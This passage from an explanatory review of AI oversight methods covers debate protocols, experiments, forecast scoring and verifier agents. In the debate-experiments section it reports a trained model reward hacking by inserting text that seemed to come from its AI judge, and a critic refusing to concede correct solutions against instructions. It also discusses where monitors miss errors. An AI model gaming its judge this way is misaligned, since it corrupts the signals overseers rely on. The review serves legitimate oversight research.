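2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim, until a human judges the last one.

The prover's reward is proportional to the estimator's error, and the prover loses if it gets the direction of that error wrong. Suppose it divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% probability of being true. The prover will most likely pick a true subclaim, for which 90% is only ten points too low. If it hides the flaw among ten subclaims again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover earns very little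 even though nobody has found the flaw.

An honest prover is sure to do well only if it knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities change the conclusion only slightly. If all its arguments are unstable, it loses even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Their guarantee against false claims also holds only on average over many questions. In July 2026 they published a correction to the paper because a mistake in the definition of stability had made the main theorem wrong.

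Li and colleagues have since found a protocol whose guarantee holds for each individual question. The critic can win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities it calculates from the argument's structure.

Suppose a claim is true if most papers on a topic are correct and support it, and the proposer says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so the proposer is wrong about at least one-sixth of all the papers. A critic who picks a paper at random from the two-thirds finds one of these errors with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. But if the proposer says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the majority. The critic might then have to check all 50, so the protocol lets the critic reject the argument as too sensitive.

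Flaws are harder to find in arguments with several levels. If a debate has a 1/4 chance of following the flaw at each of five levels, it reaches the flaw with probability 1/1,024, and it takes about 4,700 debates to reach it with 99% probability. Searching every branch could take much more work, since five levels with 99 subclaims per claim lead to 9.5 billion final claims. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgments only as verdicts, without relying on any structure in them.

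All these results assume that the human judges the final subclaims correctly. They also concern the best strategies, which training may not produce. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives an example where the judge still makes many mistakes when debaters minimise their worst-case loss, but only a few when they minimise regret (roughly, their loss compared with the best strategy in hindsight).

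### Experiments with debate

Experiments show that a critic can help a weaker judge, but only under certain conditions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which one model's verdicts serve as the reward for training another. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. In these runs, they used the known correct answers only to measure accuracy.

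When the judge saw only the solutions, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned tricks such as inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge. When the judge also saw a critic's objections, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

Debate worked only with a limit on the critic's words. In early runs without one, the critic won almost every time by writing long objections. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Late in training, the critic rarely admitted that a solution was correct, even when instructed to.

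*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without any training. A model argued for its own answer to a programming or logic problem, with or without a critic, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The score in the table averages how well the judge classified right and wrong answers. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had done its own checking.

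| Debater and judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% and 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% and 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the instructions | 99% and 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% and 53% |

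In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds a mathematics task and describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

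A single objection provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. But when Kenton and colleagues trained with a deliberately weakened judge, letting the first model answer the critic brought accuracy almost up to the level they had reached with the normal judge.

Attempts to train prover-estimator debate have been less successful. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used a one-billion-parameter language model in both roles, on questions about long texts. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or stopped giving useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn through training, but such a small model is a weak test of the protocol.

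### Scoring the system on questions that have resolved

A forecast that nobody can check today may be easy to check next year. Suppose a system gave a probability of 70% to each of 100 unrelated events, and 70 of them happened. The standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so we can be about 95% confident that events of this kind happen between 61% and 79% of the time when the system gives them a probability of 70%.

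This record carries over to a new question if the question could just as well have been one of the original 100. There are several common reasons why it might not:

- *A longer horizon.* Good forecasts for next month are weak evidence about forecasts for 2035. Researchers can test long-range forecasts on past events by using a model trained only on older text, but that is a different model from the one they want to use.
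- *Shared causes.* If all 100 outcomes depended on whether there was a recession, the record is closer to one observation than to 100.
- *Missing outcomes.* Fluri and colleagues point out that nobody can check a prediction that a suspect will commit another crime if the suspect is in jail.
- *Effects of the forecast.* A forecast of a water shortage may persuade people to use less water, which makes the shortage less likely.
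- *Different behaviour.* A system that can tell which forecasts will be scored could be accurate only on those.

### Reports from verifier agents

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects evidence about another agent's work. Six language-model roles have separate jobs, such as listing the claims in an answer, deciding what to check, running the checks and reviewing the results. An ordinary program then combines the results into a verdict, so no model can award a pass by itself. The system outputs a report with the claims, checks, evidence and verdict.

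In one experiment, the verifier was used to choose among five attempts at each of a set of command-line tasks. On 36 tasks, some attempts had passed the official tests and others had failed. The verifier's top choices included a passing attempt on 30 of these, compared with 24 when the same model only scored a record of each attempt. In another experiment, an agent that received the verifier's feedback while it worked solved 73 of 87 tasks, up from 63 without the feedback, but took about ten times as long.

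The report that Sun and colleagues call a certificate does not meet the definition used for greatest common divisors and primes, because a verdict of "verified" does not imply that the answer is right. The checks together are meant to imply this, but language models decide which checks are necessary and whether the results are good enough, and nobody has proved that they decide correctly. On two of the 36 tasks, the system verified an attempt that had failed the official tests. On two others, it rejected the only passing attempt because it applied a requirement too literally. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the system is not a complete proof system and that its certificates can be wrong.

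Individual parts of a report can still be conclusive. One task was to write a fast program that finds an eigenvector of a matrix A, which is a nonzero vector v such that Av = λv for some number λ. One attempt passed all the official tests, which checked its correctness on only nine different matrices. The verifier tried 4,083 and found one where the program fails. Its rows are approximately (−5.4 × 10²³, −5.4 × 10²³) and (−0.53, 0.93), and the program returned v = (−1, 0). The second entry of Av is about 0.53, but the second entry of λv is 0 for every λ. Anyone can repeat this multiplication, so the matrix is a certificate of error even if the rest of the report is unreliable.

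### A decision that depends on 2035

Suppose a town can supply 20 million litres of water a day and uses 18 million. An AI system gives a 70% probability that demand will exceed supply in 2035. A new reservoir would cost $40 million and take eight years to build, so the council has to decide now. A shortage without the reservoir would cost $100 million.

The council can begin with the weaker claim that the probability of a shortage, p, is above 40%. Not building costs an average of $100 million · p, while building costs $40 million, so building is cheaper on average whenever this claim is true. The council doesn't need to know whether 70% is the right figure, but it still has to trust the two cost estimates.

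Next, the council asks the system to divide its forecast into parts. The system gives an 80% probability that the town will have at least 115,000 people in 2035, and a 75% probability that residents will use at least 175 litres each per day. If both are true, demand will be at least 115,000 · 175 = 20.1 million litres a day, which is more than the supply. The chance that at least one is false is at most 20% + 25% = 45%, so the probability of a shortage is at least 55%. The council can check this calculation itself, but it still has to trust the system for the 80% and the 75%.

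A critic might then discover that the population forecast counts a planned housing estate twice, an error the council could confirm from its records. If correcting this lowered the 80% to 60%, the guaranteed minimum would fall from 55% to 35%, and the argument would no longer justify building. But a debate cannot settle whether people will want to move to the town. If the critic finds no error, that supports the forecast only to the extent that the critic would have found an error if there were one.

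The council can't wait until 2035, but it can look at similar forecasts from the past. Suppose an older version of the system, trained only on data from before 2017, gave each of 20 other towns about a 70% chance of a shortage by 2026, and 14 of them had one. If such shortages happened only 40% of the time, the chance of seeing 14 or more would be less than 1%. This is good evidence that p is above 40%, if the newer version is at least as accurate, the 20 outcomes were largely independent and this town is similar to the others.

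A verifier agent could confirm that the population figures match official statistics and that the arithmetic is right, but not what demand will be in 2035. Under the rules of Sun and colleagues, a report that listed the demand check as required could at best give the verdict "partial", meaning that every available check succeeded but a necessary one was unavailable.

### How much reliance the evidence can justify

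| Evidence | Reliance it can justify |
|---|---|
| A certificate for a weaker claim | Full reliance on that claim, whichever system produced it |
| Certificates for some parts | Full reliance on those parts, with doubt about the whole no greater than the combined doubt about the rest |
| A debate that the answer won | Some reliance, depending on how often the same critic and judge miss errors of the same kind |
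| A record on resolved questions | Reliance on an average rate, for questions like those in the record |
| A verifier's report of an error | Full reliance once someone has reproduced the error |
| A verifier's report of a pass | Some reliance, depending on how often the verifier passes wrong answers on similar tasks |

For debates and verifier reports, an overseer can estimate the miss rate by planting errors. Suppose the system is right half the time, a debate catches 80% of the planted errors, and right answers always win. A winning answer then has an 83% chance of being right, since 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 · 0.2) = 0.83. But the system's own errors may be harder to find than the planted ones. If the debate catches only 20% of them, the chance falls to 56%, barely above the 50% the overseer started with.
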